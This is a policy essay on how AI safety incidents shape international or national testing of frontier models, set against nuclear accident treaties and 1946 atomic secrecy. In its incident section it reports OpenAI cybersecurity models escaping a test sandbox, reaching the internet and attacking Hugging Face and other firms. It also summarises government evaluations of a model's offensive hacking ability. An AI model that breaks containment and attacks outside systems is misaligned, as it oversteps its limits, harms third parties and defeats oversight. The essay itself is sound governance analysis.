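# Whether high-profile safety incidents accelerate or fragment international AI oversight

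## Who tests frontier models, and what shared or national oversight means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere, so a government with no domestic AI industry may still have to deal with any damage they cause. International AI oversight is the set of arrangements governments use to try to learn what these models can do, share what they learn, and act on it. These arrangements are new; Britain founded its testing body in 2023, and the European Union's power to demand access to a model took effect only in August 2026.

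Publicized failures put pressure on these arrangements. Governments can respond by building a shared evaluation regime, in which several of them test models together, exchange results or accept one another's findings. They can also turn to national-only control, in which one government tests and restricts models itself and withholds access or results from the others. Both happened in 2026, sometimes within weeks of each other and after the same event.

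### What counts as an incident

Here, a safety incident is a publicized event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, escaped its intended limits, or showed a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard. This includes accidents with victims, near misses in testing, and disclosures, and governments have different ways to respond to each.

In January 2026 the European Commission began formally investigating the social network X and its AI tool, Grok, because doctored sexual images, some possibly of children, had spread on X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, so it did not need a new AI law or a laboratory to begin.

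A failure in testing comes to light while someone is still examining the system, but rules written for products on the market may not cover it. In 2026, OpenAI models built for cybersecurity work escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) during a test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a digital library popular among developers, as Marta Granados Hernández recounted in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, counted three more firms among the targets of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. These were more than near misses, because intruders got into all four firms.

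A disclosure need not involve anything going wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities, and it withheld the model from general release. Nobody had been attacked, but other people now knew about the capability. A disclosure can also concern a safeguard that fails. According to CEPA, British government testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

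Governments hear of accidents from victims, but they mostly hear of near misses from the company responsible. In late 2026, British law did not require AI developers to report incidents to a regulator or another government. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how "serious AI incidents and near misses" could be identified and reported. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the absence of mandatory reporting among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Any list of known near misses is therefore skewed towards the companies that disclose them.

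### How a government tests a model

In Britain and the United States, governments test models under access agreements with the developers, often before release. Testers receive the model itself or a connection to it, and the developer may also remove safeguards. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says developers frequently provide models with "reduced or removed safeguards". A model sold to the public refuses many requests to write attack code, so testing it with safeguards in place measures those refusals rather than the model's underlying ability. Removing the safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around them.

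Testers then give the model tasks and repeat each one, because it can succeed once and fail the next time. They report their findings to the developer, who can fix faults before release, and they may brief other agencies or publish.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from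 first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The model completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22. It was the first model to finish the range. The next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI did not state whether Anthropic had switched off the safeguards.

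Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate; the usual exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 30%, a second institute that made only five attempts would see no complete takeover about one time in six, and might report that the model could not do it. Results also depend on the token budget. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep rising beyond that. Two governments can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake, so they have a practical reason to agree on methods before they compare results.

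The simulation was also easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, which imitated industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems. CEPA nonetheless described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", which AISI had not shown. Governments without their own access to the model have to rely on summaries like CEPA's, which can overstate the results.

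### What each body can demand

AISI has money and standing but no legal power over the companies it tests. It lists £66 million in funding per financial year and pre-deployment access to leading models, and CEPA credited it with evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. It also cannot stop a release. The Commons committee wanted statutory powers of access because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action if the state and the company disagree about its safety.

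Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory testing in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) gives the argument that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it passed a law alone. Events in the spring of 2026 lend some support to his position. AISI had no power to compel anybody, yet it was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge Mythos, evidently because of expertise and trust. This does not resolve the committee's harder case, in which a developer hears an unwelcome finding and releases the model anyway. The government's own position was not entirely settled either. In October it had tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026)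 interpreted the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. CAISI also works by agreement. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, and Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, citing a spokesperson, that those partnerships continued under updated terms. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Staff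 from across government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments, so foreign governments may never learn what the testers found. The agreements give CAISI no veto over a release. The Commerce Department can block foreign use, however, and used that power in the June directive, a letter of 12 June 2026 that required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models.

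The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) connects bodies of this kind. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members later renamed it at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Brazil and Israel have set up their own institutes but are not on that list. The Network runs joint tests and issues guidance, but it cannot order a developer to give access to a model or a member to share a result.

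The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, is the only body discussed here with legal power over the model itself. *Article 92* of the Act allows it to evaluate a model if a developer's written answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the Union's market or society at large. It can request access through a programming interface or even to the source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which also lists the power to require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission prefers to begin with informal compliance talks.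 The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office's powers are weakest before a model is released. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Office can learn about a model early. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act may therefore not cover a near miss in a company's own laboratory. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which reported on the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

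Anthropic admitted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for cyber defence, only after a standoff that The Next Web described as lasting weeks. By September 2026, ENISA was testing the successor model, Mythos 5, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the work began three months after Anthropic had granted access and did not include the newest version, 5.1. In the spring, a Commission spokesperson had told reporters that the AI Office's coming powers would secure access to Mythos "if needed", according to remarks published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

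### Four questions and four outcomes

Four questions describe what happened to testing more exactly than the labels "cooperative" and "nationalist" do. Who may test the model? Can they do so before release, while a finding can still change the product? Who sees the results? Who can compel a developer to open a model, or block its release or use? In the spring of 2026, AISI had strong access to models for testing but no power to compel developers to open them or to block their release or use.

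The answers tend to fall into four patterns.

| Outcome | Who may test | Before release | Who sees results | Who can compel or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Several governments, jointly or by accepting each other's tests | Yes, for all partners | All partners, often the public | Each government at home, using common findings |
| Closed group | Approved countries | Yes for members; late or never for others | Members | Mainly the developer's home government |
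| Parallel national regimes | Each government separately | Depends on each country's law or bargaining power | Each government sees its own | Each government, within its own market |
| Closure to foreigners | The home government | Yes, at home only | The home government | The home government, which bars foreign access |

Shared testing and the closed group are both forms of shared evaluation regime, but they exclude different parties. In one case of shared testing, AISI and CAISI assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This was comparatively easy for the two governments because the developer came from neither country. Another part of the British cyber bill would create a closed group by restricting international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States),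 according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Governments can develop parallel testing regimes without being hostile to one another. The EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the Union to building its own capacity to evaluate frontier models before release, and CAISI is expanding the same capacity in Washington. Without mutual recognition, where one authority accepts another's test in place of its own, a developer goes through both. Closing a model to foreigners, by contrast, puts it entirely beyond other governments' reach.

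One incident can produce several of these outcomes. After Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, AISI tested the model and published its results. Meanwhile, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were demanding access to the model, which had found flaws in systems European banks rely on. No European institution could see those findings at the time, though ENISA later gained access as an approved partner. CAISI signed its three new agreements within a month of the announcement, and the EU published its action plan in July. The order of events does not prove that Mythos caused all of this. NIST attributed the May agreements to instructions from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, and the agreements built on two-year-old arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

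## How an accident leads to a treaty: nuclear power from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

Nuclear power offers a longer record than AI of how governments respond to accidents. After each of the three reactor accidents that alarmed people around the world between 1979 and 2011, governments turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. They adopted two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but settled for guidelines, plans and declarations after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

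### Why a shock might help governments agree

Most explanations start from the "multiple streams" framework that political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to an older "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding exist separately and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams: problems that people want fixed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which covers the public mood, elections and who holds office. When the three meet, a policy window opens for a short period after an event, and a proposal that could not pass before can now pass.

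Preparation is very important in this theory. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work through the options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), so people who want a change may need to have a solution ready. Most policy windows still close before anyone uses them.

Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful, and can create an opportunity for policy change. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, they expose a failure of policy and give people a reason to organize, though their effect varies with the time and the policy area. In a 1989 article, Oran Young applied a similar idea to the formation of international regimes, which are sets of rules that states accept in some field. He argued that a shock from outside the negotiations makes success more likely. He also listed other conditions, including terms that all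 participants can accept as fair. Fairness matters more between states than within one, because a parliament can outvote a minority but a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it. The shock therefore has to sway the governments that the treaty would burden.

Together these ideas describe a sequence. An accident gets attention, and people argue about who or what to blame, which shapes what a remedy should fix. Somebody puts forward a proposal, often an old one, and governments adopt or weaken it. Then interest fades, and anything they left out becomes harder to add.

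### Three Mile Island: reform at home

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. No significant radiation escaped the containment structure and nobody was physically hurt, according to Fischer's history of the IAEA. The accident still got enormous attention. Utilities around the world ordered eight new plants in 1979 and cancelled fourteen earlier orders.

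Specialists concentrated on how operators and their instruments worked together. In October 1980 about 700 of them, along with energy officials, met in Stockholm and found no safety reason to limit nuclear power. They recommended better training and clearer controls, which companies and national regulators could introduce without a treaty. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collected and shared incident reports so that staff at one plant could learn from mistakes at another. Several countries also sped up the transfer of safety oversight from their nuclear energy agencies to independent regulators.

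Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, recommended international conventions on prompt notification of accidents and on mutual assistance. The agency's Board of Governors turned both down because it thought clear guidelines would suffice. The board did welcome a larger safety programme, provided that voluntary contributions paid for the 1979 expansion. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that national authorities bear ultimate responsibility for safety.

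The guidelines took years to produce. Szasz's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), which reprints the later treaties with notes from 1986, dates the guidelines to 1983 and 1984. One set covered emergency assistance, and the other covered reportable events and the exchange of information when radioactive material crosses a border. Neither set was binding, and no foreign government had a strong reason to insist on binding rules, because none had contaminated land or injured citizens.

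The accident did help one international project that was already under way. The IAEA had long wanted a worldwide system for reporting incidents but had met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential and might embarrass a plant's manufacturer or operator. In 1978 the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began setting up its own system. Three Mile Island gave the work more impetus, a trial started in January 1980, and in 1983 the IAEA opened the system to all its interested members. The next accident happened in the Soviet Union, whose nuclear industry, Fischer judged, had learned little from Three Mile Island.

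### Chernobyl: two treaties in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the rest of the world learned of it two days later. Fallout spread across Europe. The doses outside the Soviet Union were small; UN scientists put the highest regional average in Europe at 1.2 millisieverts over 70 years, half of what a person receives from natural background radiation in one year. But governments had to decide quickly which food was safe, and they set such different limits that one country could reject strawberries that another allowed. Foreign governments complained specifically that nobody had warned them.

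Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, went to Moscow in early May. The board made its decision on 21 May, and experts from member states drafted both conventions in Vienna in July and August. The General Conference, where all members sit, adopted them at a special session on 24–26 September, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Fischer called this a speed record for agreements between governments.

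The drafters had earlier texts to build on. The IAEA's published record of the negotiations reproduces both sets of guidelines alongside the working drafts, and the preamble to the assistance convention (IAEA, 2019) refers to the agency's work on the assistance guidelines. Neighbouring European states had also signed bilateral agreements that served as precursors, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's (2019) collection on nuclear law after Chernobyl. It is impossible to tell how many weeks these texts saved, but much of the technical work was already done when governments accepted binding rules on the two subjects, seven years after refusing to do so in 1979.

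The first convention created a notification duty, a legal obligation to tell other governments about an incident. The duty applies when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and has crossed or may cross a border. The state where the plant stands, whoever owns it, must report what happened, when and, if possible, exactly where. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the composition of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Under the second convention, a state asked for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, but it may decline, and the two sides may agree on payment.

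The convention's duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, because the states that had them would not accept international rules for their military sectors. India complained about this gap at the signing, and the five recognized nuclear powers declared that they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities. *Chernobyl*, a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, recommended amending the convention to cover lesser incidents as well as accidents.

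Neither convention gave foreign experts a right to inspect power stations or made any safety standard binding. At the same special session, governments agreed that "each country is responsible for ensuring the highest level of safety". The IAEA could only offer visits. Since 1982 it had been sending Operational Safety Review Teams, each with five or six foreign experts and two or three of its own staff. A team spent about three weeks at a plant, examined management, maintenance and emergency planning, and sent the government recommendations.

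After Chernobyl, more governments wanted these visits. The IAEA carried out six in 1986 and eleven in 1989, then five to seven a year from 1990 to 1995. By the end of 1995, all but three member states with working reactors had received at least one. Outside review had become normal, but the IAEA still needed an invitation, much as the AISI needs developers' consent to access their models.

Governments returned to the harder subjects later, and each took longer than the last.

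| Agreement after Chernobyl | Adopted | Time since the accident | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and assistance conventions | September 1986 | 5 months | Warn affected states; answer requests for help |
| Joint Protocol on liability | September 1988 | 2 years 5 months | Let victims under one liability treaty claim under the other |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | June 1994 | 8 years | Report on safety and accept questions from other states |
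| Liability protocol and compensation convention | September 1997 | 11 years 5 months | Provide far more money for victims, including those abroad |

The group that drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety left out the IAEA's detailed safety codes because it feared freezing standards that would need to change. The 1997 protocol on liability was less successful, even though the Soviet Union's refusal to compensate foreign victims had shown the need for it and some 80 states took part in the negotiations. It raised the minimum liability of a plant's operator from $5 million to roughly $430 million. Only 15 states signed, 14 of them in the first year, when, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency put it, "motivation and impetus were both still strong". By early 2006 five had ratified, and only two of those, Argentina and Romania, had nuclear power. By contrast, the early notification convention now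 has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

### Fukushima: a weaker text for everyone

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and about 160,000 people fled. Other governments had seen some of the weaknesses beforehand. Documents obtained for Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* show that, at the 2008 meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, these governments criticized Japan for its slow overhaul of a reporting system that had used falsified inspection data and urged it to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes. They had no power to make Japan act on either point.

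In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, tried to strengthen this kind of review by proposing that countries with nuclear power accept regular outside reviews (IAEA, 2011). The agency might, for example, choose one plant in ten at random and review those plants over three years. Members would consent in advance, so nobody would have to amend a treaty.

The head of an established agency had this proposal ready three months after the disaster. Over the summer, successive drafts weakened it by putting more emphasis on voluntary action, because many countries resisted mandatory inspections, according to Eco-Business' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*. Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved* reported that diplomats blamed American pressure in particular, and that Switzerland called the result "a considerable step backwards". The General Conference endorsed the plan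 unanimously on 22 September.

This defeat came while some governments were still pushing for binding rules, so fading interest cannot explain it. At the United Nations that same day, French president Nicolas Sarkozy called for mandatory inspections, and Germany, Canada, Singapore and others said they were disappointed with the plan, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*.

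Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required states to ensure that plants were designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The expensive requirement was that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants". In spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the conference met on 9 February 2015, reached no consensus, and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

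For new plants, the declaration is at least as demanding as the Swiss text, since it also covers early releases of radiation. It is weaker for old plants, where states are to reassess safety periodically and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The principles guide governments "as appropriate" and are not binding under international law. Governments did agree to report on how they apply them and to review one another's reports, which critics can cite. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, called the outcome a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*.

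The United States and Russia led the opposition to the Swiss proposal, even though relations between them were at a low point over Ukraine. Both had reason to worry about the rules for old reactors. France's main utility was spending about $220 million per reactor on safety upgrades (about $13 billion for 59 reactors), while American companies expected to spend about $30 million per reactor (about $3 billion for roughly 100). China and India were building new reactors, which are cheaper to adapt, and gave the proposal some support. Singapore has no reactors, and its ambassador told the conference that nuclear safety concerned every state (Foo, 2015, *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*).

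In addition to citing the cost, opponents argued that parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment and that a harsher convention might put off countries that already disliked peer review (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). The ratification history of the 1997 liability protocol gives the first argument some support. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought the opposition was mainly political, because some countries would have found it very hard to ratify the change at home.

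A two-thirds majority could have adopted the amendment, according to elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*, but the parties decided to proceed by consensus. Rafael Grossi, who chaired the conference, warned that a "split, two tiered" regime would be a clear loss. Governments therefore chose weak rules for everyone over strict rules that would bind only the willing. Governments that want to test AI models together face much the same choice if the United States declines to join.

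### Why notification passed and inspection failed

Chernobyl was the only one of the three accidents to spread fallout across many national borders, and the only one to lead to a treaty within months. Three Mile Island released very little, and the wind carried most of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific. This fits the theory that accidents lead to treaties when the harm crosses borders, but the three accidents differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

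Comparing the responses to Chernobyl alone is more informative, because every proposal followed the same shock. Proposals on notification and assistance passed in five months, while binding safety standards failed and better liability rules took eleven years. Blame probably explains part of the difference. Soviet silence was an obvious fault, and a duty to notify other countries addressed it directly. The reactor's design was also at fault, but other governments could treat that as a Soviet problem, since their own reactors were mostly of other types and many had the protective shell that Chernobyl lacked.

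Cost mattered at least as much. A duty to notify other countries of accidents costs a government almost nothing until it has one of its own, and in return it receives their warnings. Inspections and refits cost money immediately, and they cost the most in countries with many old reactors, whose agreement matters most. Having a proposal ready helps governments move quickly on measures they are already willing to accept, but Amano's plan shows that it does not overcome objections to cost.

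Testing a frontier model before release resembles inspection more than notification. Outsiders need access to valuable property, the results may delay a product, and the burden falls on a few companies in two countries. If the nuclear pattern holds, an AI accident will probably lead to an agreement on reporting incidents well before one on shared pre-release testing.

### Treaties written in advance for an AI crisis

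In March 2026, a month before Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, the London institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first. The paper also argues that a crisis could briefly weaken their resistance, so governments should have texts and institutions ready.

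Under the plan, states would settle the scope, main obligations, wording and general approach to compliance of a draft treaty before a crisis. The rest would be modules that negotiators could match to the crisis. Governments could help with the drafting without committing themselves, because enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty would be left until adoption. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which had existed as a full American-led draft for years before governments were ready to agree. Kigali is good evidence for drafting early, but it offers little evidence about what a crisis adds because no accident prompted it.

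The plan also calls for "red lines", or agreed descriptions of unacceptable risks, that would set off particular procedures. Using AI to help design a biological weapon, for example, would start a reporting protocol. National testing bodies such as the AISI would get formal crisis mandates. Governments would define trigger conditions in law. Once a crisis met them, the authorities could, subject to the courts, demand data quickly, restrict a system's operation temporarily and contact their foreign counterparts. The Network could host rapid-response teams, starting with a closed group of allies that already share intelligence, without China. These changes would give testers some of the power that the AISI lacked in spring 2026.

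The evidence for the plan comes mainly from three other crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, every major economy suffered at once, and governments could work through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most governments fell back on national measures. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis most readily leads to lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on the major powers, experts in the field have authority, and a coordinating body already exists.

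Fukushima fits that list poorly. The harm was undeniable, nuclear engineers had authority and the IAEA already existed, yet the attempt to adopt binding rules failed. The only missing condition was equal harm, and the list does not separately include the unequal cost of the remedy, which was a major reason the Swiss amendment failed. The paper also attributes the lack of nuclear conventions before Chernobyl to Cold War tensions. In Fischer's account, however, the IAEA's board thought guidelines were enough, and the governments he names as defending national responsibility were all Western.

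The weakest part of the plan is that the draft would defer enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty, the questions on which Amano's reviews and the Swiss amendment failed. Deferring them makes a draft easier to write, but negotiators would then face them during an emergency. Competition may make these questions harder to settle for AI than for reactors, because an accident at one nuclear plant hurts the whole industry, while an AI company may gain if a rival has to stop. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rated AI as less favourable to coordination than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions, though these ratings are one author's qualitative judgements.

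A draft treaty may also suit the wrong kind of accident. The 1986 duty to notify applies only when radiation crosses a border or might do so, which means it would probably not have covered Three Mile Island, the near miss from which other operators had the most to learn. The duty falls on the state where the plant stands. An AI model can come from a company in one country, run on computers in a second and attack targets in a third, so a treaty copied from the nuclear one would leave unclear which state must give the warning.

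Modules are meant to deal with this, but they cannot help if the fixed core has the wrong scope. The assistance convention suggests that broad wording is safer. It covers any "radiological emergency", which it doesn't define. Brazil made the first request for help under it in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. The convention worked even though that accident had almost nothing in common with Chernobyl.

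Time may be the greater difficulty. The 1986 conventions came too late to help with Chernobyl, but they prepared governments for the next disaster of similar seriousness, which came 25 years later. Software incidents can spread faster than governments can meet. WannaCry had gone around the world, and a lone researcher had stopped it by buying a domain name, before any government could have called a conference. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that multilateral talks would be too slow in an emergency, so they also want shutdown mechanisms and direct lines between officials.

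A treaty prompted by the next AI incident could still arrive late. The EU cybersecurity agency's tests of Mythos 5 were already one version behind. The notification convention took five months to adopt and another month to enter into force. At that speed, an AI treaty would first apply to models that did not exist when the accident happened. A list of named models would be out of date before any country ratified it, so the treaty would have to tie its duties to developers or to levels of capability.

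## How security fears close a technology to foreigners: atomic secrets in 1946 and Anthropic's models in 2026

Reactor accidents led governments to share at least their warnings. But in 1946, forty years before Chernobyl, fear over the same technology led the United States to close its atomic research to Britain, which had helped it build the bomb. Whether governments share information depends largely on how officials interpret an event. After a meltdown, they tend to assume that other plants may have the same fault, so telling foreign operators makes everybody safer. A spy who hands over a uranium sample does harm by spreading knowledge, and telling more people adds to that harm.

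Alarm about a leak or a new weapon also tends to move decisions from safety bodies to security agencies. A safety body usually wants more testers, because another laboratory may find a fault that it missed. A security agency sees each additional holder of a secret as a risk. It also gets more blame for admitting one spy than for excluding a hundred friendly scientists, so it has little reason to make exceptions. Nationality is an easy criterion to write into a law or an order, and allies are excluded too unless somebody powerful argues for them.

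Governments can easily see a dangerous AI capability as either a threat or a useful tool. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, governments everywhere need to know about it, and some may also want to use it.

### How Britain lost and regained American atomic secrets

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their work on the atomic bomb. British scientists, whose early calculations had helped persuade American officials that a bomb was feasible, joined the American laboratories. In 1944 the two leaders privately promised to continue the collaboration after the war, and in November 1945 Truman and Attlee called for "full and effective cooperation" in a signed memorandum. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements.

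Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed a spy ring. The public heard about it in February 1946, when Canadian police detained the suspects. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal and given the Soviets small samples of uranium.

By then Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill was two months old. It was mainly meant to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, and the first version encouraged scientists to circulate basic research. After the news from Ottawa, senators changed a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control" and created a category of "restricted data" that covered almost everything about atomic weapons, fissile material and its use for power. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed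 on 1 August 1946, also barred exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, and it made no exception for Britain.

The spy affair better explains why the Act was so strict than why the United States wanted to keep its monopoly. It broke while a committee was still writing the rules on information, and it weakened the people who favoured openness. But it did not produce the bill, and it probably does not explain the exclusion of Britain on its own. A rival bill that the War Department had backed in 1945 already contained severe penalties for breaching secrecy, and in April 1946, before the Act passed, Truman refused to help Britain build its own production plant. Senators' ignorance of the Quebec agreement also mattered. By Churchill's account, McMahon told him in 1952 that there would have been no such Act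 if senators had seen the agreement.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Limited exchanges with the United States resumed in between, but the 1950 arrest of Klaus Fuchs, another spy from the British wartime team, ended talks on a fuller partnership. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and later that month Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to amend the Act. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. The amendment let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement on 3 July 1958. Britain regained access after twelve years, by which time it had learned to build much of what the Americans were withholding.

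A reactor at Windscale in northern England caught fire six days after Sputnik was launched. Macmillan withheld the full report on the accident, partly because he feared it would turn Congress against the agreement to exchange secrets with Britain.

### Security agencies take charge, April to June 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and agencies use the model to repair their own software before attackers had a similar one. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). At this stage the company largely chose which foreigners got access. It let the AISI test the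 model but kept European institutions waiting.

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* recounts that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

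On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the leading roles in frontier testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent body NIST, was only one of several offices they had to consult. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full text of the order in the Federal Register, does not mention allied governments as testers or as recipients of the results.

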